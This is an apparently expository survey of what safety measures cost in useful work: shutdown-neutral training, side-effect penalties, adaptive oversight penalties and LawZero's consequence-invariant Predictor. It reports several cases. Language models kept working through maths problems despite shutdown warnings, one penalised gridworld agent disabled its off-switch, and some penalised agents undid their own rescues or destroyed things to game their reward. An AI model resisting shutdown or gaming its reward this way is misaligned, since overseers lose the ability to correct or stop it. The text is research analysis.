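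The language models answered questions about imagined tasks. In one, a model could produce an analysis scoring 5 or 3 if shut down after 50,000 steps, or one scoring 9 or 7 if shut down after 100,000. The target was to choose the 5 and the 9 equally often and never the 3 or the 7. Because of how the researchers estimated neutrality, even a perfectly random choice between the two lengths would have received a neutrality score of only about 0.90.

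The last column comes from a different test, in which a model could give up points to make a later shutdown more likely. In one prompt, doing so lowered the model's score by 2 points at either shutdown time but raised its expected score from 5.10 to 5.50, because the later shutdown had the higher score and became more likely. A fully neutral model would refuse this trade. Neutral training reduced the share of answers that accepted it by 5 to 20 percentage points, and by 17 to 27 percentage points in a follow-up test where there was less to gain. Most answers in the main test still accepted the trade, so the low cost was measured in models that had learned only part of the intended behaviour.

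Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the usefulness score leaves out an important loss. On the board with the 4-move button, an agent that always presses it collects 3. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 2.5, or 17 percent less, yet both have a usefulness of 1. Thorstad adds that the loss in coins has no upper limit, since a longer run could make any number of coins available. As a share of the best possible total, the loss stays below half with two possible run lengths, but it could approach 90 percent with ten equally likely lengths.

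Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness, which they plan to measure in later experiments. They chose their measure because an agent that maximised its total score would have to prefer longer runs, and might then resist shutdown. They also don't expect a released agent to pick its own lifespan at random. It could usually change only the chances of shutdown at different times, and a neutral agent would refuse to give up any score to do that. In the prompt above, an agent that refuses forgoes 0.40 points, or 7 percent of the expected score available.

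A neutral agent could also make the delivery agent's mistake. If both routes carried some chance of interruption, it would take the short one, which is better if the agent isn't interrupted and no worse if it is. Unlike a compensated agent, it gets more reward for better results in short runs, so it has a reason to leave its work in good order when doing so has no downside.

### From gridworlds to larger systems

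Collecting coins on a small board is very different from running a company's software. On the board, the agent can delay shutdown only by using a marked square. The researchers can also calculate the best possible score for each length of run, whereas nobody knows the best possible result of an hour's work on a large program.

Cullen and colleagues accept that their simple agents and environments are a limitation. They reply that a rough estimate of the best score is enough, and that many rival proposals are hard to test on today's agents. They also expect neutrality to carry over to new situations fairly well, because the rule is simple and is easy to reward accurately, since developers can easily observe when an agent shuts down. They plan to test agents that operate computers and websites.

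The language-model experiments address only part of the objection. The models chose between descriptions of finished work and didn't do any of it, so a high usefulness score meant little more than choosing 9 over 7. This was easy enough that untrained models already scored at least 0.993. The experiments are better evidence that training can change a model's choices about shutdown than that it preserves the model's ability to work.

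Random choice is difficult for language models. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that leading models fail to sample properly from simple distributions. For example, when they write multiple-choice questions, they strongly favour C as the correct answer. The neutrality scores suggest that training can largely overcome this problem when there are two options, but an agent that chooses among many stopping times might need random numbers from an external source.

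Thorstad also doubts that developers need to accept this drawback, since clearer instructions may be enough to stop models from resisting shutdown. He discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which three of thirteen models kept working through a list of maths problems in 88 to 95 percent of trials after a warning that continuing would trigger their shutdown. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. In a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, telling three leading models exactly how to shut down eliminated the resistance. An instruction has almost no drawbacks, so it is the easier remedy for a model that reliably follows it. But Cullen and colleagues intend neutrality as a failsafe for models that have acquired bad goals, and those models are the least likely to follow such an instruction.

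## Penalties on side effects and the useful work they prevent

People can stop an agent only once they notice what it is doing, and by then it may have broken something they can't repair. Developers can try to prevent such damage with an impact penalty, which lowers the agent's reward when it changes the world, but nearly all useful work changes the world too.

### How a penalty changes the agent's choice

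Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the general form, written here with λ for their μ:

U = u − λR

Here u is the reward for the task, R is the agent's impact measured against a baseline world, and λ is the weight the developer gives to impact. Armstrong and Levinstein chose as their baseline a world in which nobody ever managed to switch the system on. Later researchers have mostly used one in which the agent is on but does nothing.

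Suppose an agent has three options. Action A gains a task reward of 10 with an impact of 4, action B gains 7 with an impact of 1, and inaction gains nothing and has no impact. Their scores are 10 − 4λ, 7 − λ and 0. The agent picks A if λ is below 1, B if λ is between 1 and 7, and inaction if λ is above 7. Switching from A to B loses 3 of the 10 points of task reward, and switching from B to inaction loses the other 7.

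The owner's loss can be very different from the loss in task reward. If each unit of impact does harm worth 0.5, A is worth 8 to the owner and B is worth 6.5, so a penalty that moves the agent from A to B leaves the owner 1.5 worse off. If each unit does harm worth 3, A is worth −2 and B is worth 4, so the same penalty leaves the owner 6 better off.

In this example the best λ is the harm done by one unit of impact, because the agent then weighs impact as its owner would. A developer can't apply that rule in practice, because the harm varies from one unit of impact to another and nobody knows it in advance.

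### Two measures of impact

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by the options that the agent has destroyed. The calculation has four steps:

1. Work out the baseline state, for example the one the world would be in if the agent had done nothing.
2. For every possible state, calculate how easily the agent could reach it from the baseline and how easily it could reach it from where things now stand. Reachability is 1 for the state the agent is already in and 0 for a state it can never reach. With discounting, it falls as the number of steps grows.
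3. Record how far the reachability of each state has fallen, and count any rise as zero.
4. Average these falls over all the states.

In one of their test worlds, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again. A slightly longer route pushes it to one side. Suppose there are 100 states, and pushing the box into the corner makes 60 of them unreachable, while pushing it aside makes only 10 unreachable. Without discounting, the impacts are 0.6 and 0.1, so the agent has a reason to take the longer route.

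A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent could restore the baseline state. In this world, the agent can't do so after either push because it ends up on the far side of the box. Both routes therefore get the maximum penalty, and agents trained with this measure put the box in the corner. The measure would also penalize breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred, because neither can be undone.

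Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and have it learn how much reward it could earn on each. Before every action, the agent compares what it could earn after the action with what it could earn after doing nothing for a moment. Its reward for action a in state s is

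R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

where Qᵢ is the reward it could still earn on auxiliary goal i and ∅ stands for doing nothing. Suppose that doing nothing leaves the agent able to earn 6 on one goal and 4 on another, and that some action would change these to 3 and 5. The changes add up to 4, out of a total of 10. With λ at 0.67, the value used in most of their experiments, the action loses 0.4 × 0.67, or about 0.27.

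Random goals can work because damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. A broken machine, for instance, hinders everyone who wanted to make something with it. In one of the small worlds that Turner and colleagues tested, five random goals were enough to stop the agent from wedging a crate in a corner.

Turner and colleagues made the measure count gains as well as losses because of shutdown. If an agent is about to be switched off, disabling the switch increases the reward it can get on almost every goal, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage the agent from doing so. In their test, a version that penalised only losses disabled the switch. The full version left the switch alone and was switched off before it reached its goal, so it achieved the best possible safety result but received no task reward.

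Outside that test, counting gains can also discourage the agent from improving things, as Krakovna and colleagues observe. An agent that repairs a bridge makes many goals easier to achieve, and this measure counts that as impact.

The two measures also differ in how much computation they need. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, so a world with a billion states would need 10¹⁸ comparisons. Attainable utility preservation needs one learned estimate for each auxiliary goal.

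### Wanted effects that count as impact

Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty on irreversible actions to a ban, because a ban would rule out useful tasks such as making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. With a penalty, a large reward for the omelette can outweigh the broken eggs, while a small saving of time doesn't outweigh a broken vase.

This works when the useful effect is worth much more than the harmful one, but it fails when a harmful effect is smaller than a harmless one. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions each make a product worth 10, but one releases 4 tonnes of oxygen and the other releases 1 tonne of poison. With a penalty of λ per tonne, their scores are 10 − 4λ and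 10 − λ, so the system picks the reaction that releases poison for any λ between 0 and 10 and closes the plant above that.

The penalty can also discourage benefits that nobody thought to ask for. Lindner and colleagues point out that if the plant's system found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would give the system a reason not to use it.

A penalty on side effects has to weight some kinds of change more heavily than others. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) discusses an AI system whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact is measured by mass displaced, that shift is far larger than the death of everyone on Earth. A developer could weight each kind of change by how much people care about it, but then somebody has to write down what people care about, which the penalty was supposed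 to make unnecessary.

Better prediction could make this loss worse. Almost any movement eventually changes the weather, so an agent that could predict such changes in detail would find that everything it did had a large impact. Lindner and colleagues expect such an agent either to do nothing or to need a λ so low that the penalty no longer prevents real harm. If they are right, an impact penalty becomes less useful as the agent becomes more capable, a serious handicap for a design that has to compete with systems that get stronger every year.

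Armstrong and Levinstein's partial answer is to describe the world by millions or billions of coarse facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and compare how probable these facts are with and without the AI system. Suppose the system makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then swings a close election. That wouldn't count as a large impact, because nobody could have predicted it from the breakfast. Lindner and colleagues thought this approach promising, but in 2021 they knew of no working penalty based on it.

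Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest ways to exempt the effects people want. The easiest is to leave the system's message out of the impact calculation, but then nothing restrains what the message contains.

A more careful version of the penalty exempts one particular success. Suppose people buy one of 1,000 stocks on the system's advice and announce a year later whether it beat all the others. A random pick would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. The penalty compares the world where the system picked the winner with the world where a random pick won, so it doesn't count the resulting wealth but still counts the system's other effects. This works only for successes that could have happened by luck and that people can recognise afterwards.

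"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" gives an example in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and people want to aim a laser at it. A single low-impact system would refuse to help, since saving the planet is an enormous impact. So people ask one system for the horizontal coordinate and another for the vertical one, and design each to evaluate its impact as if the other were switched off. With the other off, the laser would miss whatever the system answered, so a correct answer counts as low impact. Both systems are actually on, so both answer correctly and the laser hits. The scheme fails if either system can detect that the other is running, which rules it out for most agents that work in the world.

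### Finding a value of λ that works

The useful range of λ can be much narrower than the 1 to 7 in the opening example. If B had an impact of 2.5 instead of 1, the agent would pick B only for λ between 2 and 2.8. A developer who started at 30 and kept halving λ would see the agent do nothing at 3.75 and pick A at 1.875, and would never try a value in the useful range.

If B's impact were 2.8 or more, no λ would make the agent prefer it. B would gain no more per unit of impact than A, so at any λ low enough for B to beat inaction, A would score at least as well as B. The agent can therefore fail to prefer a moderate action at every λ, even though that action does less damage than A and more good than inaction.

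Armstrong and Levinstein warn about this kind of search. A developer might lower λ a million times while the system does nothing, and the next reduction might take it straight to dangerous behaviour. They add that there may be no safe value of λ, because news that the system had done anything could by itself change economic policy or the future of AI.

λ also has no natural size, since it converts units of impact into units of reward. If the developer measured impact in units half as large, every threshold in the example would halve. Turner and colleagues deal with this by dividing the change in attainable utility by its total. In their test worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode and leaves the agent unable to earn anything on any auxiliary goal. The change then equals the total, and an agent that earns 1 for reaching the goal keeps 1 − λ. With λ at 0.67 it keeps 0.33, and with λ above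 1 it never finishes the task. This gives the developer a ceiling to start from, though only in worlds built like that.

Published results can make choosing λ look easier than it is. For each penalty in each world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best average performance. They measured performance with a score that included safety and was hidden from the agent. A developer releasing an agent into an unfamiliar setting has no such score, so these experiments show how well a penalty can work with a good λ, but very little about how to find one.

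### Baselines that reward undoing good work

If a side-effect penalty uses the obvious baseline, the world as it was when the agent started, the agent loses reward even for changes it didn't cause, so it has a reason to stop other people from making them. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer and the agent only has to walk to a goal on the other side. With the starting state as the baseline, agents trained with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it. They scored 0 on a scale where 0 is this interference and 1 is the desired behaviour, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

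Comparing the world with one in which the agent had never acted solves that problem but creates another. In a second test, the belt carries a vase toward a drop, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the agent keeps losing reward for as long as the vase stays whole. Many of the penalised agents saved the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, a behaviour researchers call offsetting.

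Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step the vase is intact, and 18 steps remain. Leaving the vase safe brings a total penalty of 18, while putting it back might bring a penalty of 2. A larger reward for the rescue wouldn't help, because the agent collects it whether or not it puts the vase back. The agent without a penalty scored 0.98 in this test, so here too a penalty with the wrong baseline was worse than no safety measure.

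Turner and colleagues proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, leaving it off incurs no penalty. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues combined with this baseline did well in both the restaurant test and the vase test.

To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a belt, the developer also has to simulate what would happen next if the agent stopped acting. That simulation can be misleading when inaction is dangerous. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this agent wouldn't be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but then the developer needs a safe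 driving policy before the penalty is useful.

The stepwise baseline also prevents a kind of offsetting that people want. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go out and buy groceries. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent loses reward once, when it opens the door, and gets nothing back for closing it, so, like the indifferent agent that doesn't save its work, it has no reason to do so. They considered the problem unsolved in 2021, since the known baselines either allowed both wanted and unwanted offsetting or prevented both.

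### Measurements in SafeLife

SafeLife was an early attempt to measure these losses in something larger than a toy world. Wainwright and Eckersley (*SafeLife 1.0*, 2019) based it on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid and earns reward for creating patterns in marked squares or removing red patterns. The side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs fragile green patterns, which have no effect on its reward.

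Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state, excluding the agent's own cell and its goals. They then tested the agents on 100 fixed levels of each kind, running every level 10 times. Each table entry gives the average share of the task completed, followed by the side-effect score.

| Task | No penalty | λ = 1.0 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
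| Create patterns, static world | 0.48, 0.35 | 0.42, 0.21 | 0.26, 0.13 |
| Remove patterns, static world | 0.76, 0.27 | 0.70, 0.19 | 0.49, 0.12 |
| Create patterns, random growth | 0.48, 0.27 | 0.29, 0.23 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Remove patterns, random growth | 0.76, 0.28 | 0.29, 0.10 | 0.01, 0.01 |

In static worlds, a λ of 1.0 seems like a reasonable tradeoff between completed work and disturbance, but it slows the agent down. On the creation task, the agent completed about an eighth less work, caused 40 percent less disturbance, and took an average of 773 steps instead of 499. On the removal task, the number of steps more than doubled, from 69 to 153, so the small drop in completed work understates the loss in performance.

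The penalty did much more damage in worlds with random growth. Cells there keep changing by themselves, and an agent judged against the starting state loses reward for all of those changes. Some agents responded by destroying the sources of the growth. On the removal task with λ at 0.5, disturbance of the randomly growing yellow patterns rose from 0.09, about what chance alone produces, to 0.91.

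In a third kind of task, the agent only had to find the exit. It succeeded 64.0 percent of the time without a penalty and 6.7 percent with λ at 0.1, and the penalty made the green patterns no safer. Wainwright and Eckersley concluded that the penalty "almost always reduces agent performance". But they had expected little from such a crude penalty, and they named relative reachability and attainable utility preservation as possible better alternatives.

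In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) took up the second of these. Their agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers used its observations to train a small network that compressed each view of the world into a single number, and raising that number became the agent's only auxiliary goal. The agent spent the next million steps learning how far it could raise the number. It spent the remaining 3.9 million learning the task, while the researchers increased λ from 0.001 to 0.1. The comparison agent trained on the task alone for all 5 million steps.

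| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | higher | 28% |
| Remove patterns, few green cells | about the same | about 75% |
| Create patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Create patterns, random growth | 111% | 39% |

Turner and colleagues also trained agents with a penalty on every changed cell, much like the one in the original SafeLife experiments. Those agents consistently earned less reward and usually earned none with random growth. A better measure of impact and a better baseline therefore avoided much of the earlier loss of reward. The team tuned the settings on the first task only and kept them for the other three, apart from some changes to the training schedule. This suggests that a λ chosen for one task can work for similar ones.

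The choice of λ still mattered. In a separate series of runs on the first task, the default setting kept 98 percent of the reward with just over half the side effects. With λ at 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Computing time also rose, from 6 hours on a graphics processor to 8 for each run.

It is surprising that the penalty raised reward, because a penalty can't increase the highest task reward an agent could earn. The comparison agents must have been some way short of the best policy. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide learning in a useful direction. A rival with better training might already have found that improvement by other means, so a developer shouldn't rely on it. Turner and colleagues also tested their agents on the same levels used in training, usually only eight of them, whereas Wainwright and Eckersley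 used a separate set for testing. The two studies' designs differ too much to show exactly how much of the loss disappeared.

### Adjusting λ during use

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses a simple rule to adjust λ while the agent works. The developer chooses an acceptable rate of violations instead of choosing λ in advance.

At each step, the agent gives every available action a score for usefulness. Several weaker models, the overseers, score each action too. The penalty is the sum, over all the overseers, of the difference between their score for the action and their score for a designated cautious action. This has the form of attainable utility preservation, but with the overseers' opinions in place of auxiliary goals. The agent takes the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty. Afterwards, λ changes by

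η × (loss − target)

where the loss is 1 if the action was a violation and 0 if it wasn't, and η sets the size of the steps. With η at 0.1 and a target of 10 percent, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean action lowers it by 0.01. Nine clean actions cancel one violation, so λ settles only when violations make up about one action in ten.

Overman and Bayati prove that this works even if the situations the agent meets are chosen to make the method fail. If λ starts at zero and the agent always takes the cautious action once λ reaches some value L, the violation rate over T steps exceeds the target by at most (L/η + 1)/T. If L is 0.8 and η is 0.1, the excess is at most 9 percentage points over 100 steps and 0.09 percentage points over 10,000.

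They tested the method on two text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five overseers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each checked for one kind of ethical violation, such as dishonesty or physical harm. The cautious action was the one with the fewest violations. Each figure is an average over ten runs of 100 steps.

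| Policy | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 ± 7.3 | 30.0% | 435.0 ± 0.0 |
| 15% target | 12.7% | 55.5 ± 7.6 | 12.0% | 343.3 ± 42.5 |
| 10% target | 10.9% | 49.0 ± 8.3 | 8.2% | 332.2 ± 41.6 |
| 5% target | 6.2% | 39.5 ± 12.9 | 6.1% | 316.2 ± 60.9 |
| Always cautious | 0.0% | 35.0 ± 8.1 | 0.0% | 250.0 ± 80.0 |

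In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the 10 percent target halved the violations and lowered the average reward by 9 percent. If the ranges are standard deviations, that 5-point drop is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it may be noise. The 27 percent drop at the 5 percent target is about 3 standard errors, so it is probably real. At that target, the agent earned only 4.5 points more than the always-cautious policy.

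The effect is clearer in *Pendragon Rising*, where the 10 percent target reduced the reward by 24 percent, a drop much too large for chance to explain. The loss from the same target therefore depends heavily on the task, especially on how often misbehaviour earns reward. On a benchmark of real software problems, the share of tasks solved fell from 29.0 percent with no penalty to 15.3 percent at a 10 percent target.

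The game results may overstate how much useful work an agent must give up to be safe. The researchers identified the cautious action by having a model count the violations in every available action before the agent chose. A developer with such a model could have the agent choose the most useful action among those with the fewest violations. This would probably achieve more than the always-cautious policy, which breaks ties at random, and would still cause no avoidable violations. The penalty is more valuable where nobody can count violations in advance and developers have only the overseers' rough scores.

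Overman and Bayati also compared their method, which adjusts λ, with attainable utility preservation at a fixed λ. In a small simulation, an agent crosses a grid of cells inhabited by animals, which are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. At almost the same violation rate, about 23 percent, the agent with the adjusted λ earned a reward of 70 and the agent with the fixed λ earned 62. The fixed λ was too strict for winter. In one winter run of 70 steps, the agent with the fixed λ stood still for up to 33 steps in a row and visited 19 cells, while the agent with the adjusted λ visited 36.

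Agents with equal violation rates can still do unequal harm, because the rule counts a step that harms one animal the same as a step that harms ten. In that winter run, the agent with the adjusted λ harmed 55 animals and the other harmed 19. In the matching summer run, the figures were 61 and 88. Over the two runs, the agent with the adjusted λ harmed slightly more animals, 116 against 107.

The method also adds computation at every step of the game, about 25 extra scores with five overseers and about five possible actions. Somebody or something must also notice each violation soon after it happens. Overman and Bayati show that moderate delays and random errors in this feedback do limited damage, but a systematic error can permanently shift the violation rate.

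They acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. The rule raises λ only after a violation, so it can't find the right λ for an accident that must never happen. A developer still has to choose that λ in advance, and a cautious choice may leave the agent doing very little.

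## Training without feedback from consequences

An agent with an impact penalty still learns from the results of its actions; the penalty only changes how much each result counts. Under consequence-invariant training, developers never select a version of a system based on what its outputs caused or what they expect its outputs to cause.

The most detailed proposal of this kind is the Scientist AI Predictor from LawZero, a nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. In mid-2026, Bengio and colleagues published the Predictor's requirements and a safety argument, but not a finished system.

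### What developers may and may not do

The rule applies to the training score, the way training updates the network, and the choice between saved copies of the network, called checkpoints. A developer may release the checkpoint with the lowest error on the fixed training data, but must not switch to another because its forecasts came true more often in public use. If the other checkpoint models the world more accurately, the developer loses that improvement, at least for now.

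The rule also excludes reinforcement learning that rewards a system for bringing about some state of the world. But developers may record what happened after release and add it to the dataset for the next training run.

This exception differs from the feedback that the rule excludes because the Predictor treats a published forecast as one of the causes of what followed. In the bank-run example, retraining on published outcomes could raise the forecast chance of a run from just above 60 percent to 90. But if the Predictor's new data include both the forecast and the run, its next version can attribute part of the run to the forecast instead of concluding that the bank was weak.

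Commercial pressure is harder to exclude. A company that drops an unpopular version and designs the next one to please more customers is selecting systems by their consequences, even if its training code doesn't include them.

Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically and illustrate it with a marker on a number line. Each turn, the marker moves one step left or right. Its chance of moving right equals the published forecast, limited to between 25 and 75 percent, so any forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could therefore drive the marker to +10 while making only correct forecasts, by forecasting a 75 percent chance of a move right whenever the marker is below 10 and a 25 percent chance whenever it is above.

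A consequence-invariant predictor has to treat left and right as mirror images, because nothing in its evidence distinguishes them. If it forecasts a 75 percent chance of a move right at −5, it must forecast a 75 percent chance of a move left at +5. Steering to +10 needs a 75 percent chance of a move right at both positions, so the symmetry rules it out. Steering to 0 remains possible, since 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and haven't worked out how many real questions have enough symmetry for the protection to be strong. They require the training process to be symmetric but not every half-trained predictor, since half-trained predictors will make some lopsided errors.

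### Labelled evidence, predictions and the guardrail

Training begins with a labelling step called contextualization, in which software rewrites each source as a statement that is true as it stands. The software records direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as a claim that someone made, with its source and date. In an example from *AI Safety*, the dataset records that a company called its product safe on a certain date, and the Predictor has to infer whether the product is safe.

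The Predictor takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it might return 0.05 for rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Training pushes these probabilities toward the Bayesian posterior, which is what an ideal reasoner would believe after updating its starting probabilities on the whole dataset.

Suppose 80 percent of similar products are safe, and companies call their products safe 95 percent of the time when they are and 90 percent of the time when they aren't. A company's claim that its product is safe then raises the probability of safety only from 80 to 81 percent. If a laboratory test passes 90 percent of safe products and 20 percent of unsafe ones, a pass raises that probability from 80 to 95 percent. A model that learned to imitate company statements would mostly repeat that the product is safe.

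For harder questions, a second trained model, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that might account for the evidence. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is and averages over several explanations. If a record reports that someone claimed X, one of the proposed facts must be that X is true, so training forces the Predictor to estimate how likely X itself is.

A layer of ordinary code, called the scaffold, decides whether to release the answer. It asks the Predictor how likely some specified harm H is if people receive the answer and how likely H is if they don't. It withholds the answer when

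logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold) ≥ α

where logit p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p) and α is a threshold that the developer chooses. LawZero's example is a question about whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance that they would at 55 percent, and the chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm at 30 percent. If the chance of harm without an answer were 5 percent, the difference would be about 2.1, which means that releasing the answer multiplies the odds of harm by about eight.

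The formula gives every doubling of the odds the same weight. A rise in risk from 1 in a million to 2 in a million counts as much as a rise from 10 to 18 percent, so a strict threshold could block many useful answers because of tiny risks. Bengio and colleagues prevent this by replacing very small probabilities with a fixed minimum, but this can hide real increases. With a minimum of 1 in 10,000, a rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 20,000 would count as no increase.

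### How the Predictor handles its own influence

To model the effect of publishing a forecast, the Predictor treats publication as an action that someone takes in the world. The scaffold looks for a forecast q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

where Q is the Predictor's probability for event y given the context x, and "do" marks something that people make happen instead of something they merely observe. In other words, q should still be the Predictor's forecast after people have read it.

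In the earlier example, an event has a 70 percent chance of happening if nobody reads a forecast. The solution for that event is 75 percent, which retraining on published outcomes reaches only after several rounds. The Predictor can also report the 70 percent, because it can estimate what would happen if the scaffold published nothing. It could therefore give both a counterfactual oracle's answer and an accurate public forecast, without withholding a forecast from any customer.

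It can do this only if it has learned how people respond to forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome and adding the results to the dataset. Such trials could replace erasure episodes and would take fewer resources, but people's behavior in them may be a poor guide to how savers would react to a warning about their bank.

Some questions have several forecasts that would be accurate once published. In the bank-run example, these are 10, 60 and 90 percent, and the scaffold has to choose between them by explicit rules that people can audit. One acceptable rule is to pick the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, which would be 10 percent. This still steers the outcome, but through a rule that people chose openly rather than one that training produced unnoticed. In the simplified Covid example, no forecast would be accurate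 once published. The scaffold would choose the one with the smallest error, 50 percent, which would still be off by 50 points.

### What the safety bound depends on

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The bound is R times C. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the bound is one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out.

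They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users means wrongly approving 100 messages to each. If one predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes all 10,000. But a neural network's mistakes are seldom independent. A predictor that generally underestimates the harm of flattery could make most of them, and the share of predictors that cause serious harm might then be closer to one in 100 than to one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

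Bengio and colleagues offer the figure only to give a sense of scale, and their proof doesn't assume independence. They also state that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. Searching for dangerous predictors could show that R is too large, but finding none wouldn't prove that R is small. The theorem shows what developers would need to establish, but it doesn't yet give them a probability they could rely on.

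LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) goes further and claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the Predictor's probabilities, since coordinated deception would make them less accurate. But the design could still have an alignment tax, because most users want a system that writes, plans and acts, which takes more than accurate probabilities.

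### What reinforcement learning adds

Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes three uses of reinforcement learning in today's leading models. Reasoning training uses answers that a program can check, alignment training uses human approval, and agentic training rewards completing tasks with software tools or other people.

Reasoning training has produced some very large gains. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that such training raised R1-Zero's score on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. The consequence-invariance rule may not forbid all such training. A model can't change a fixed answer key, so rewarding it for matching the key doesn't reward it for changing the world. The Predictor could perhaps get a similar benefit from its Explainer, which Bengio and colleagues compare to the written reasoning of current models. A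 sketch of a proof can justify more confidence in a conjecture than a direct guess. Nobody has yet shown that the benefit would be as large.

The rule clearly forbids training on approval, which is much of why users preferred InstructGPT to a far larger raw model. It also forbids training an agent on the results of its actions, and there is little evidence of how much performance this loses. Cursor's live training brought only small gains, but the model had already had a great deal of reinforcement learning.

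BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026) describes a science agent that its developers trained from GLM-5.3-Flash by reinforcement learning on research tasks written by physicists. The agent scored 7.1 on the FrontierPhysics benchmark, compared with 33.3 for Claude Fable 5.2. The original model scored no higher than the agent, so this training added at most 7.1 points. Such a small gain on a hard test is weak evidence of how an agent would perform with no outcome training at all, since GLM-5.3-Flash was already a finished model.

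The Predictor's performance remains unknown, as LawZero had listed no results for it by late November 2026. The research it had listed included work on whether language models can detect disturbances in their own processing. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published that month, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

### The cost of the replacements

A developer who gives up learning from consequences has to pay for other things, beginning with labelled data. Bengio and colleagues list what the labelling software must achieve but provide no finished algorithm. Running such software might be fairly cheap. If a language model could convert text at 20 cents per million tokens, converting 10 trillion tokens would cost 2 million dollars.

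Accuracy is a bigger problem. If the software produced a billion records and wrongly marked one claim in 10,000 as a fact, the dataset would contain 100,000 unsupported "facts". If the labelling model was trained on human approval, its errors might also favour what people like to hear.

The Predictor also can't start from an existing language model, because that model has already learned to imitate unlabelled text, so a developer has to pay for all of pretraining again. Bengio and colleagues would accept converting an existing language model as an experiment to test whether the method improves safety and reasoning. That would be much cheaper, but it wouldn't show how well a Predictor built from scratch would perform.

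Sampling explanations adds computation to every answer. Suppose the probabilities from different explanations vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaging 100 explanations leaves a standard error of 0.03, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 900. If the Predictor must estimate six probabilities for each explanation, 100 explanations require 600 estimates. The guardrail requires answers to two more questions about harm, which brings the total to 1,800. This may not be a large disadvantage, since a language model that writes several thousand words of reasoning also runs its network several thousand times.

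Withheld answers are another recurring loss. If the guardrail withholds 2 percent of a service's 10,000 daily answers, and 10 of those withheld would have done harm, then 190 customers a day lose a harmless answer, compared with the 100 who lost answers to a 1 percent erasure probability. Erasure affects customers at random, whereas the guardrail would repeatedly withhold answers from people who work on dangerous subjects, such as toxicologists.

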